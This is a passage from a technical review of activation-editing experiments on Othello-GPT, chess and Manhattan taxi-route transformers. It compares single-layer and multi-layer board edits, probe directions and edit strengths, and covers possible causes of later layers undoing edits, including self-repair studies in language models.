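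Here the new board came from a different game. The earlier positions still described the original game, so the later layers kept receiving information that contradicted the edit. Li and colleagues expected a single edit to fail in this situation. But in an example with ten moves of input and an edit after layer 4, the model clearly separated the legal moves on the new board from the illegal ones, though its probabilities were uneven. The probe readings in later layers were somewhat noisy but stayed close to the new board.

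Baldwin then ran about 28,000 of these edits and measured how much probability the model gave to illegal moves. Edits after layers 4 and 5 worked best, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. The board mostly reverted to the original game if the edit came too early, and if it came too late, the new vector lacked what the model needed to produce legal moves.

The edits may all come from a single pair of games, which would make the experiment smaller than it looks. Baldwin combined every partial sequence of one game with every partial sequence of another. With 59 partial sequences from each game and eight layers, one pair gives 59 × 59 × 8 = 27,848 edits, which is close to the reported total. If only one pair was used, the edits are far from independent, and the ranking of neighbouring layers could differ for another pair. The agreement with Hazineh and colleagues on the middle layers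 is therefore stronger evidence than the number of edits.

The best layer to edit also depends on what the edit changes. Baldwin trained a probe for which colour moves next and found that editing this after layer 1 gave the lowest error. The model then largely rebuilt its board to fit the new player, with some mistakes. Its board was still fairly coherent when the edit came as late as layer 3.

Another edit failed when it was made at only one layer. Baldwin trained a model on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, then tried to change which corner the model predicted the player would favour. After a single-layer edit, the predictions reverted to what they had been. Repeating the edit at several layers changed the top move in some cases but never fully removed the old preference. So editing a single layer can be enough to change a disc but not another property, even one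 that a probe reads with 99% accuracy.

### Can the results be compared with the multi-layer edits?

The single-layer and multi-layer experiments differ in much more than the number of layers:

| Experiment | Layers edited | What the edit changes | Measure | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Five at the best setting | One tile | Error count | 1,000 per set |
| Nanda and colleagues | All eight | One tile | Error count | 1,000 |
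| Hazineh and colleagues | One | Whole board, to one that differs by the last move | Cosine similarity of scores | 50 games |
| Nanda | One | One or two discs | Log-probabilities, case by case | A few |
| Baldwin, adding directions | One | One or two tiles | Probabilities, case by case | A few |
| Baldwin, overwriting | One | Whole board, to one from another game | Probability of illegal moves | About 28,000 |

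The edit in the two-move test replaces the whole board, but the old and new boards are nearly the same. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found that a move in standard Othello flips 2.2 discs on average, so two boards that differ only in the last move differ on about six tiles: the two tiles played on and the discs that each move flipped. The two-move test is harder than the one-tile benchmark in that the edit changes more tiles and discards everything else in the vector, but easier in that the earlier positions fit the new board, which they don't in the benchmark. It's hard to say which test is harder overall.

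The measures are a bigger obstacle. Adding the same number to every move's score leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the cosine similarity, sometimes greatly. Suppose two openings each leave White with three legal replies, and the model gives each legal reply a log-probability of −1.1 and each of the other 57 moves one of −11. With those numbers as the scores, the cosine similarity of the two outputs is 0.96 even if the openings have no legal replies in common. Subtracting the average from each list first brings it down to −0.05. A rise in cosine similarity after an edit is a good sign, but nobody can convert it into a number of wrong moves.

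Baldwin's measure is easier to interpret but does not account for legal moves that the model misses. A model that put all its probability on one legal move would get a perfect score, even though failing to rank the other legal moves would raise its error count.

The closest match to the original benchmark is the work of Brodjian and colleagues. They train models of the same size as Othello-GPT and flip one disc after a 20-move opening. Two of their three editing methods write to the vector only once. The first uses the probe's pseudo-inverse, W⁺:

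*new vector = old vector + α × W⁺ × (target reading − current reading)*

With α = 1 this is the smallest change that moves the probe's reading exactly onto the target. It takes all 64 tiles into account at once, so an edit to A1 shouldn't change the reading for B2, though it may still change B2 for the model if the probe's directions aren't quite the ones the model uses. The second method learns a map directly from boards to vectors and overwrites the vector at one layer. Brodjian and colleagues also conclude from their comparison of layers that the model assembles the board in its middle layers. However, their main test of an edit is whether it moves the prediction towards the moves that are legal on the new board, so this isn't an error count either.

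As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a sweep of single-layer edits on Othello-GPT scored by the error count. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing one layer already had a positive effect in Li and colleagues' experiment. This is encouraging, as the paper says, but the only single-layer edit in that experiment's sweep comes after layer 8, so it gives no information about the middle layers. Nanda and colleagues plot error rates for different sets of layers, but their text gives no figure for any single layer.

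Later work has mostly edited every layer. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of models trained on several variants of the game, does so and lists single-layer tests among the open questions. Lee and colleagues also edit every layer, trying ten strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for each test case. A single-layer sweep would need the same kind of search.

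## Does an edit at one layer work in other models of games and maps?

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) compares editing a chess model at several layers with editing it at each layer on its own, using the same score for both. Editing the best single layer worked almost as well as editing several. This comparison is missing for Othello-GPT. Single-layer edits have also changed the predictions of a model trained on taxi routes and of an Othello model trained on two sets of move names, although both tests were easier in some ways than changing one disc in the middle of a game.

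### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The models read the usual written record of a game (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3) and predict it one character at a time. For every square, he trained linear probes to distinguish 13 states, which are empty or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. The best probes on the 8-layer model got 99.1% of squares right, compared with 75.0% for probes on a network with random weights.

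For each test case, he found the piece the model was about to move, such as the pawn on C2. He removed it from the real board and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the model's vector, but left the game record unchanged. Then he sampled five moves from the model and counted how many were legal without the pawn. The error count from the Othello benchmark would not work here because a model trained on human games gives bad moves a low probability even when they are legal, so its top N moves need not be the N legal ones.

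Without an edit, only 41.0% of the 8-layer model's moves were legal on the changed board, because the model usually still moved the deleted piece. Karvonen's best edit covered four layers, which he lists as 4 to 7, and raised this to 90.4%. For the 16-layer model, the best edit covered five layers (every other one from 5 to 13) and raised the share from 40.5% to 92.0%. He used 5,000 test cases.

The edit did more than make the model avoid the deleted piece, which alone could have earned a high score in this test. Of the edited 8-layer model's moves, 90.4% were legal on the changed board but only 81.8% were legal on the original, so at least 8.6% were legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving onto the vacated square. Ordinary mistakes can't account for these moves, because the unedited model made illegal moves on the original board only 0.2% of the time.

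Karvonen then edited the 8-layer model at one layer at a time:

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the changed board (%) | Difference from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

The edit at layer 5 came within 4.9 points of the four-layer edit. The difference looks larger in terms of failures, since 14.5% of the moves were still illegal instead of 9.6%. (Karvonen's caption calls the best layer 4, probably because he counts from 0 there and from 1 in the table. In that case the four-layer edit covered layers 5 to 8, and the best single layer is the one that Nanda usually edited in Othello-GPT.)

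With no edit, the score was 41.0%. Editing layer 8 barely changed it, much like the late edits to Othello-GPT, and editing layer 1 or 2 made it worse. An edit that was too weak, or that later layers undid completely, would leave the score near 41%, so the early edits must have damaged something. They may have been too strong. Karvonen found it crucial to make a single-layer edit stronger than a repeated one, but he doesn't report whether he tuned the strength separately for each layer. A strength that suits layer 5 may be too much for layer 1, where the vector is the sum of fewer additions, so the true curve could be flatter than the one in the table. Karvonen concludes that single-layer edits are less robust because so much depends on choosing the right layer.

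Karvonen also doesn't state at which positions he edited the board. He does mention that adding the vector to a layer's bias term has the same effect as editing the residual stream, and changing the bias would apply the edit at every position. A chess move takes several characters, so an edit at only one position would cover only part of the move. If Karvonen edited every position, the earlier columns of the grid no longer represented the old board as clearly, so the sweep doesn't test Li and colleagues' reason for expecting a single edit to fail.

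### Strength and direction

The right strength for the edit varies from case to case. When Karvonen searched for a strength that worked in each test case, he found one that produced legal moves in about 98% of cases. This is an upper limit, because the search uses the correct answer. The result suggests that many of the failures at a fixed strength came from the strength rather than the direction.

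He also tried to calculate the strength from the probe's output:

*strength = (current reading − target reading) / (drop in the reading per unit of strength)*

Suppose the probe's reading for "my pawn on C2" is 6, the target is −10, and each unit of edit strength lowers the reading by 4. The strength is then 16 / 4 = 4. Karvonen's results with this method were consistently 1 to 2% worse than with one strength for all cases, so bringing the probe's reading to the same target every time does not guarantee a better edit.

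Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured how the best strength changes during a game. Their chess model has 12 layers, and they define an edit vector for each layer and position. As in Karvonen's test, the edit removes the piece that the model was about to move:

*new vector = old vector + η × (length of the normalized old vector) × (direction of length 1)*

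The direction here is the negative of the probe's direction for that piece, and η sets the size of the edit relative to the model's own activations. Davis and Sukthankar tried 41 values of η between 0 and 2 on the first 25 moves of 500 games. They then added up the probability that the model gave to moves that were legal on the new board. After the first move, a well-chosen η brought this total to 92% on average. The best value at move x was close to

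*0.3 + 0.7 × e^(−x)*

This value is 0.56 for x = 1 and 0.33 for x = 3, and it soon settles at 0.3. The range of values that work also narrows. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that later in the game the vector contains finer detail, which a strong edit overwrites.

They did not compare editing one layer with editing several. But if the best edit strength also changes during a game when only one layer is edited, a sweep that uses the same strength for every move will underestimate how well editing one layer can work.

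An edit's success also depends on its direction. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar compared ordinary linear probes with probes trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They report that edits succeeded 88% of the time with the ordinary probes and 41% of the time with the autoencoder-based probes. An experimenter who had tried only the autoencoder might have concluded that the model hardly uses its board.

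### A chess board with no effect on the moves?

A newer chess study seems to contradict these results, though it did not edit any activations. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) conclude that in most of their 24 models, the board that a probe reads plays no causal role in the prediction. They had various computer opponents play White against each model and counted how often each opponent forced a mistake. One opponent always chose the legal move that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the model depended on that board, this opponent should have forced mistakes often.

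It was fairly weak. Against a model trained in the standard way on 10 million random games, it forced a mistake in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for an opponent that moved at random and 97.2% for one that looked ahead for illegal replies.

However, these figures count two kinds of mistake: illegal moves and wrong predictions that the game is over. Balogh and Jelasity also give the figures for illegal moves alone, and there the order is reversed. The opponent that attacked the board forced an illegal move in 13.4% of games, compared with 9.3% for random play. It also came out ahead of random play in 11 of the 12 models trained on random games, though in some cases only just. Illegal moves are the mistakes that a wrong board should cause, so the weak overall result is not good evidence that the board has no effect. (Nor does the reversal prove that it has one, because moves that confuse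 the probe may also be difficult for the model in other ways.)

Balogh and Jelasity also have more direct evidence. They computed which small changes to the vector would most improve the probe's board and which would most improve the predicted move, and the two directions were almost at right angles in every model. They also checked the illegal moves that the board-attacking opponent had forced. In a model trained in the standard way on 16 million human games, only 19.3% of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The rest were illegal on that board too, so an error in it can't explain them.

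But all these measurements come from after the last layer. Karvonen's edit had almost no effect there either, even though the same kind of edit worked well at layer 5. Once the model has computed its move, the board information that remains can be accurate without affecting the output. So the results are compatible with a model that uses its board in the middle layers. Repeating the gradient comparison at those layers would be a better test.

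### Moving a taxi to another intersection

The clearest success for a single edit is in a model trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The model has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. Its input is an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as N, NW and E. The researchers who trained it had concluded from its routes that it had not learned a coherent street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the same model and disagree with that conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026).

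They tested whether the model uses its internal location by changing it. Two intersections, X and T, each lie one move from the goal D, but in different directions. The prompt has only three tokens: the origin, the goal and one move, which takes the taxi to X. At the third token, Beckmann and colleagues edited the vector once, at layer 11:

*new vector = old vector + 1.5 × (feature of T) − 1.5 × (feature of X)*

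An intersection's feature is the average vector there minus the overall average. The edit succeeds if the model's top choice among eight directions and "end" is the move that leads from T to the goal.

This happened in 93.0% of 200 scenes. It never happened without an edit, which is unsurprising because the correct move from X is different in every scene. The more useful control, which used the features of random intersections, succeeded in 8.0% of scenes, so just disturbing the location does not often produce the right move.

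Beckmann and colleagues chose layer 11 because it scored best in a sweep over the layers. They also picked the strengths from 25 combinations, whose success rates ranged from 49.0% to 93.0% on the same 200 scenes. The 93.0% is therefore a best case, but the edit also usually worked in a larger test, which used the same settings on all 24,877 suitable scenes, covering 4,202 intersections. It worked in at least one scene for 99.3% of the intersections, in more than half of the scenes for 94.0%, and in every scene for 65.8%. The 99.3% is generous because there are about six scenes per intersection and one success is enough. On average, the probability of the correct move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%.

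The best layer to edit again comes before the best layer to read. Beckmann and colleagues identified the current intersection most accurately at layer 18, seven layers after the layer where the edit worked best. The direction mattered here too. With directions from linear probes instead of averages, the edit succeeded in at most 59.0% of scenes at any layer they tried.

They also repeated the experiment on other taxi models. The table gives the share of intersections for which the edit worked in more than half of the scenes:

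| Trained on | Layers | Vector size | Best layer to edit | Share of intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random routes | 48 | 1,600 | 11 | 94.0% |
| Random routes | 48 | 384 | 31 | 88.5% |
| Random routes, with an extra training objective | 48 | 384 | 27 | 87.1% |
| Shortest routes | 12 | 768 | 10 | 14.9% |
| Shortest routes with noise | 48 | 1,600 | 46 | 16.9% |

The best layer ranges from 11 to 31 even among 48-layer models trained on the same kind of routes. An experimenter who tried only layer 11 in all of them could easily conclude that single edits don't work in the smaller ones. In the two models trained on shortest routes, however, the current intersection is hard to read from the activations. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections can be read reliably, so the edit probably had no good feature to change.

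The short prompt makes the test easier because, after one move, hardly any earlier positions can contradict the new location. On longer routes, the model relies heavily on earlier positions. When Beckmann and colleagues erased location information from them on routes of 27 to 34 moves, they could read the current intersection correctly in 14.8% of cases, down from 99.8%. Keeping the information in only the most recent of those positions raised this to 60.0%, and keeping it in the last six raised it to 91.7%. An edit to the location late in a route would therefore conflict with several earlier positions that still contain the real location, which is much closer to the situation in the Othello benchmark.

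In their closest experiment on long routes, they edited four layers (10, 12, 14 and 16) in 400 states to push the model towards a wrong intersection. At the highest strength, the model's top move became illegal at the taxi's real location in 48% of cases, compared with 12% for random directions. All of these moves were legal at the wrong intersection. The 48% can't be compared with the 93.0%, because many intersections allow the same moves, so the edit can change the taxi's location in the model without making the next move illegal.

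To test whether the model represents streets, Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's feature at one position after each of layers 1 to 18, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's feature grew most at the next position. The correct intersection ranked first out of 4,516 for 76.6% of streets. In this test, the edit has to influence the next position, where each layer reads the edited position at its own depth, so a single late edit would not affect the layers before it.

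### Rotating the whole vector

In *MetaOthello*, Aviral Chawla, Galen Hall and Juniper Lovato edited one tile at all eight layers and the whole vector at one layer. They trained models with the same dimensions as Othello-GPT on variants of the game, including some models on two variants at once. One variant, Iago, keeps the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambles the move names, so the token that means C5 in Othello means a different tile in Iago.

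For the one-tile edit, Chawla and colleagues flipped or erased a disc by adding the probe's direction after every layer, with a strength of 5, and counted wrong and missing moves. A probe trained on one variant changed the predictions for another variant nearly as well as that variant's own probe did. They caution that editing every layer has the strongest effect but may go too far, and that they had not fully optimized the strength. If no layer removes any of the added direction, the eight additions put 40 times the probe's direction into the final vector.

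Chawla and colleagues tested the whole-vector edit on a model trained on both ordinary Othello and Iago. They took matching games in the two vocabularies and calculated the rotation that best turns one set of activations into the other. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the edit has no strength to tune. They fitted a single rotation to all layers and positions together. Then they gave the model an ordinary Othello game, applied the rotation at one layer, and checked whether the model predicted the corresponding moves in Iago's vocabulary.

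Their score compares the model's probabilities with the correct ones:

*score = 1 − D(correct, model) / D(correct, uniform)*

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and "uniform" gives every move the same probability. A perfect prediction scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9 because the model confidently predicted moves in the wrong vocabulary. With the rotation at any one of layers 1 to 7, the score was close to 1.

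At layer 8 the rotation worked well for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on. Chawla and colleagues explain that no layers remain after this edit, so it can only translate the output and can't redirect the computation that produced it. This can't be the full explanation, as with the late edits to Othello-GPT, because the exact vector from a real Iago game would work even at layer 8. They also suggest that a single rotation fitted to all layers may fit the late ones less well, which seems more likely to be the main problem. Fitting a separate rotation to layer 8 would show whether it is.

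They don't say which positions they rotated, but they probably rotated all of them. If they had rotated only the last one, attention would have brought in unrotated information from earlier positions, and the predictions should have worsened as the number of earlier positions grew. At layers 1 to 7, the predictions stayed good throughout the game.

Assuming the rotation was applied at every position, nothing in the old form reaches the later layers to conflict with the edit. A one-tile edit is much more exposed to such conflicts because it leaves the other 63 tiles, the rest of the vector, and often all the earlier positions unchanged.

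The rotation also leaves every disc where it is and changes only the names of the moves. It translates any half-finished choice of move along with the board, so it would work just as well if the later layers ignored the board and used something else in the vector. It does show that the model processes both vocabularies in nearly the same way. A one-tile edit is a better test of whether the model uses the board, but it can fail for reasons that don't affect a rotation. The rotation's near-perfect scores at seven layers are therefore no reason to expect that flipping one disc would work at any of them.

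Chawla and colleagues also made a smaller single-layer edit, to the model's record of which game it is playing. They used a model trained on both ordinary Othello and a variant that flips only the outermost two trapped discs. Many move sequences are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards. Adding the direction for the variant at layer 5 made the model favour moves that fit the variant's rules, while the same edit at other layers had little effect. The layer 5 edit hardly changed how well a probe could read the variant's board.

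With a variant that deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them, the edit worked at layers 2 and 3 but had essentially no effect at layer 5. This time the board changed as well, and after an edit at layer 2, the probe for the variant's board at layer 5 became more accurate, rising from 67.1% to 77.4%. The layer where an edit works depends on what the model has to recompute afterwards, even in models of the same size.

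The table lists these experiments. Each has its own measure of success, so a higher percentage in one model than in another doesn't mean that the edit worked better.

| Model | What the edit changes | Layers edited | Positions edited | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 8 layers | Deletes one piece | One (layer 5) | Not stated | 85.5% of moves legal | 41.0% without an edit |
| Chess, 8 layers | Deletes one piece | Four | Not stated | 90.4% of moves legal | 41.0% without an edit |
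| Chess, 16 layers | Deletes one piece | Five | Not stated | 92.0% of moves legal | 40.5% without an edit |
| Chess, 12 layers | Deletes one piece | Apparently all 12 | An edit for each position | 92% of probability on legal moves | Strengths from 0 to 2 |
| Taxi routes, 48 layers | Current location | One (layer 11) | One | Right move in 93.0% of 200 scenes | 0.0% without an edit, 8.0% with random intersections |
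| Taxi routes, 48 layers | Location before a move | 18 | One | Right next intersection first for 76.6% of streets | Same prompt at strength 0 |
| Othello variants, 8 layers | One disc | All eight | Not stated | Another variant's probe nearly as good as the matching one | Error count without an edit |
| Othello in two vocabularies, 8 layers | Whole vector | One (any of layers 1 to 7) | Probably all | Nearly perfect score | −2.9 without the rotation |
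| Othello with two sets of rules, 8 layers | Which rules apply | One (layer 5) | Not stated | More moves that fit the chosen rules | Little effect at other layers |

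## Why can a model ignore or undo an edit at one layer?

An edit to one layer can fail in two ways. Later layers may change the tile back to its old colour, or the tile may stay edited while the predicted moves don't change. Researchers have suggested several causes but have tested almost none of them on Othello-GPT. Comparing what the later layers add to the vector with and without the edit makes these causes easier to tell apart.

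### What happens to the edit

Every layer adds something to the vector at the last position. For any layer e, the final vector is therefore

*final vector = vector after layer e + additions from layers e + 1 to 8*

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of sum to work out how much each layer of a language model contributes to its answer.

An edit after layer e adds some vector δ. The later layers then run on a different input, so their additions may change too. Subtracting the unedited run from the edited one gives

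*change in the final vector = δ + changes in the later layers' additions*

So δ reaches the end of the network in full unless a later layer adds something in the opposite direction. But δ mostly represents a tile's colour, so the predictions change only if later layers use the new colour to raise the scores of some moves and lower others. Later layers *undo* the edit if what they add changes in a way that cancels δ, and *ignore* it if δ remains but the move scores stay the same.

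A tile can also go back to its old colour even if the edit doesn't change what the later layers add. In an ordinary game, these layers may keep adding evidence for the colour that the moves imply, and that evidence can outweigh δ.

### A disc that turns back after one layer

The most direct evidence is a single game in an appendix to Li and colleagues' paper. They flipped the disc on C4 from white to black after layer 5. The probe for that layer read the disc as black, but after layer 6 the probe read it as white again. When they repeated the edit after layer 6 and the layers that followed, the disc stayed black. Their supplementary material has 100 cases of this kind, but they don't report how often a disc turned back.

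Li and colleagues describe layer 6 as correcting the edit. The readings fit that description, but they would look the same if layer 6 had done only what it does in any game. In these made-up numbers, a positive score means black and a negative score means white:

| | Score after layer 5 | Added by layer 6 | Score after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old colour outweighs the edit: unedited run | −4 | −3 | −7 |
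| Old colour outweighs the edit: edited run | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Layer 6 undoes part of the edit: unedited run | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Layer 6 undoes part of the edit: edited run | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The two edited runs are identical, so telling the cases apart requires knowing what layer 6 adds to the same game without an edit. If it also adds −3 there, the whole edit is still in the vector but was too small. Repeated edits would hold the disc in place in both cases, so the second half of the example doesn't distinguish them either.

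The probes could also be responsible. Gradient descent chose a change that worked on the layer-5 probe, but the separate layer-6 probe might have classified the same vector as white even if layer 6 had added nothing. Applying the layer-6 probe to the edited vector before layer 6 runs would test this.

### Earlier boards and the list of moves

Li and colleagues attribute the undoing of an edit to the earlier positions, which still fit the old game. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* also says that information from the unedited positions leaks into later layers. The evidence from taxi routes makes this plausible, since erasing the location at earlier positions made the current location very hard to read. But attention adds this old information to the sum whether or not there is an edit, so the old information can outweigh δ without any layer reacting to the change.

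An earlier position contains both the move itself and a record of the board at that point in the game. Later layers could copy a tile's colour from these earlier records or work it out again from the moves.

Nanda and colleagues traced a simple case in which the model works from the moves. Attention heads in the first layer mark the tile of each move in the list as no longer empty. A probe that separates empty from occupied tiles is 76.8% accurate before those heads run and 98.9% accurate immediately after. If heads in later layers do the same, they would restore a disc that an edit had erased, but the researchers traced this only in the first layer.

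The model takes longer to work out colours. The probe's F1 score for newly flipped discs, which penalises both missed discs and false alarms, rises from about 75 in the first layer listed to 97 in the sixth. So an edit after layer 4 probably comes while the model is still computing the board.

To test whether the earlier boards reverse the edit, one could edit the tile at those positions too. The same δ can't be added everywhere, because in mine/yours coding its sign has to alternate from one move to the next, and at some earlier positions the tile was empty or had another colour. A reasonable choice is to edit every position since the disc last changed colour. If the edit now lasts, the earlier boards had reversed it. If the disc still returns to its original colour, the later layers may be recomputing that colour from the moves, which the edit leaves unchanged.

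Blocking attention from the last position to all earlier ones, in every layer after the edit, would cut off both the old boards and the moves. It would also cut off information the model needs for the other 63 tiles, so the predictions might get worse even if the edited disc stayed in place. The experimenter would have to apply the same block to unedited games to see how much the block alone worsens the predictions.

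*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, describes a milder version of a full block. The procedure makes 4, 6 or all 8 of the attention heads at one layer give equal weight to the current position and every earlier one, so those heads can no longer pick out particular positions. Applying it to Othello-GPT would show whether reversing an edit depends on finding particular moves. It can't replace a full block, because an average over all positions still contains the old boards.

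### Moves already in the vector

Nanda and colleagues' first hypothesis for why several layers must be edited is that later layers still use what earlier layers wrote. This may include scores for moves that were legal on the board before the edit, and other clues to a tile's colour. For example, the model separately records which discs the latest move flipped, so editing a disc's colour can leave behind the information that the disc has just been captured.

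Li and colleagues' best edits started after layer 4, when the first four layers had already written their information about legal moves, yet the predictions still matched the new board almost every time. That leftover information is therefore not enough to keep the old moves ranked highest, at least when later edits keep the tile changed. The gradient steps may also have removed some of it by accident. Leftover information could matter much more for edits that start after layer 6, when the model's prediction has usually settled on a legal move.

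A late edit also leaves few layers to work out the new moves. This predicts nearly the same result as leftover move scores, because in both cases the tile stays edited while the old moves still score highest. One could separate the two explanations without editing the board. In an ordinary game, one would take the vector after layer 6, remove the part that gives the legal moves their high scores, and then run layers 7 and 8. If the scores come back, two layers are enough to get from the board to the moves, and late edits must fail for some other reason. The test would have to check that the probe still decodes the board correctly after the removal, since the directions for tiles and for moves may overlap.

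*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* compares the residual stream to scratch paper, on which several layers gradually write the board while several layers are already using it. If this is right, the choice of moves may begin before the board is finished. An edit at any one layer would then come after some layers have already used the board, and later layers that are still writing the board could undo the edit.

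The table shows what we would expect to see under each possible cause. The last cause is that later parts of the network compensate for the edit, which is Nanda and colleagues' other hypothesis.

| Possible cause | Early edit | Middle edit | Late edit | Experiment to isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention brings in old boards | Tile probably reverts | Tile may revert | Tile stays edited | Edit the earlier positions too |
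| Later layers recompute the tile from the moves | Tile probably reverts | Tile may revert | Tile stays edited | Edit the earlier positions, then also block attention to them |
| Old move scores are already in the vector | Little effect | Some effect | Old moves stay on top | Remove those scores as well as flipping the tile |
| Too few layers remain | No effect | Little effect | New moves don't appear | Remove the move scores in an unedited game and see if they return |
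| Self-repair | Many layers can compensate | Fewer layers can compensate | Little compensation | Compare the later layers' additions with and without the edit |

Old boards, recomputation and self-repair make early edits fail, while old move scores and too few remaining layers make late edits fail. Any combination of causes from both groups would make a single edit work best in the middle layers, which is what the single-layer experiments found. Comparing edits at different layers therefore can't show which causes are responsible. None of these causes explains why Karvonen's earliest edits to a chess model did worse than no edit.

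### Self-repair in language models

Nanda and colleagues took their second hypothesis from McGrath and colleagues, who studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer or one MLP with its output on a different prompt, then let the rest of the network run. The replacement removes that part's contribution to the answer.

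They compared two measures. The *direct effect* is the amount the removed output itself had added to the score of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how far that score moves after the later layers run on the altered vector. If the later layers added the same as before, the two effects would be equal in size.

In the middle layers, the score fell much less than the direct effect implied. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some later MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. Such changes made up for about 70% of the loss in the middle layers. At layer 23, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variance, which measures how regular the compensation was rather than how much of the loss it made up.

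Models can learn to compensate for an edit without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. An earlier suggestion was that dropout causes models to learn this, but this model did so without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for one of their models. They define

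*self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect*

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

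Part of this effect doesn't come from any later head or MLP. Before the last linear step, the model divides the vector by a number S that depends on its length. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the vector counts for more:

*change in the score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect*

Suppose the old score is 10, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. It should matter little for the Othello benchmark, because rescaling the final vector changes all the move scores in nearly the same proportion, and the error count depends only on their order.

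These results make compensation in Othello-GPT plausible, but both studies removed a contribution to the right answer, whereas a board edit inserts a wrong fact. Both also measured the score of an output token, not a record inside the network. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the effect exists for internal features, and a tile's colour is such a feature.

### Compensation in the very next layer

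*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Othello case because it compares what one layer adds with what the next layer adds. In five of the seven model families studied, neighbouring layers' additions partly cancel each other in ordinary text, with an average cosine similarity between them of about −0.2. When the researchers scaled up one layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly, roughly in proportion.

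The cancellation is selective. If the vector changes by a small amount δ along certain directions, the next layer's addition changes by about λ × δ, so that

*what remains of the change = (1 + λ) × δ*

The change disappears within one layer if λ = −1, stays the same if λ = 0, and grows by half if λ = 0.5. Where neighbouring layers cancelled each other, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 for the strongest parts of a layer's addition.

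This matches the timing in Li and colleagues' example, where the disc turned back in the next layer. However, Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and Othello-GPT is a small model of the GPT-2 type. They also found that the correction weakens when a layer's addition more than doubles, and they suggest this may be why effective edits to language models often have to be very large. The same could be true of a single edit to a board, but nobody seems to have computed λ for a tile's direction in Othello-GPT.

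### Compensation or business as usual?

Removing a component can leave a model's output unchanged even when the model has no backup for it, as McGrath and colleagues show with a toy model. Let the output be *y = x + f*, where x normally equals some input u, and suppose an experimenter sets x to 0. If f is always −x, then y is 0 before and after. If f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise, then y is u before and after. The word "self-repair" suggests a backup that starts working when something breaks, but f does that only in the second case.

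Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is like the first case. They had four language models judge whether statements are true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carry about half of the verdict. They then set those neurons to a range of strengths, λ (not the λ of Patrawala and colleagues). At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal value, at λ = 0 they don't favour either verdict, and at λ = −1 they have the value from the opposite statement. Across this range, the contribution of a later component was close to

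*contribution = own + γ × λ*

Here "own" and γ are fixed numbers for each component. With own = 1 and γ = −3, a component contributes −2 normally, 1 when the signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed. An experimenter who only removed the signal would see a rise of 3 and might mistake it for a repair, although the component had already been opposing the signal. The contribution of a backup that switches on after damage should instead stay flat at first and then rise.

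Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two other strengths fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, and they acknowledge that another smooth curve might also fit.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives evidence that compensation can take more than one route. In the language model Pythia-410M, removing ten attention heads one at a time made certain backup heads contribute more, while other heads that normally suppress the answer almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected later heads still weakened the suppressing heads but did not reproduce the rise in the backup heads, so the backup heads must depend on some indirect effect of the removal. Their response could still be fixed, as Ahmad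 and colleagues would expect, but looking only at direct connections would miss it.

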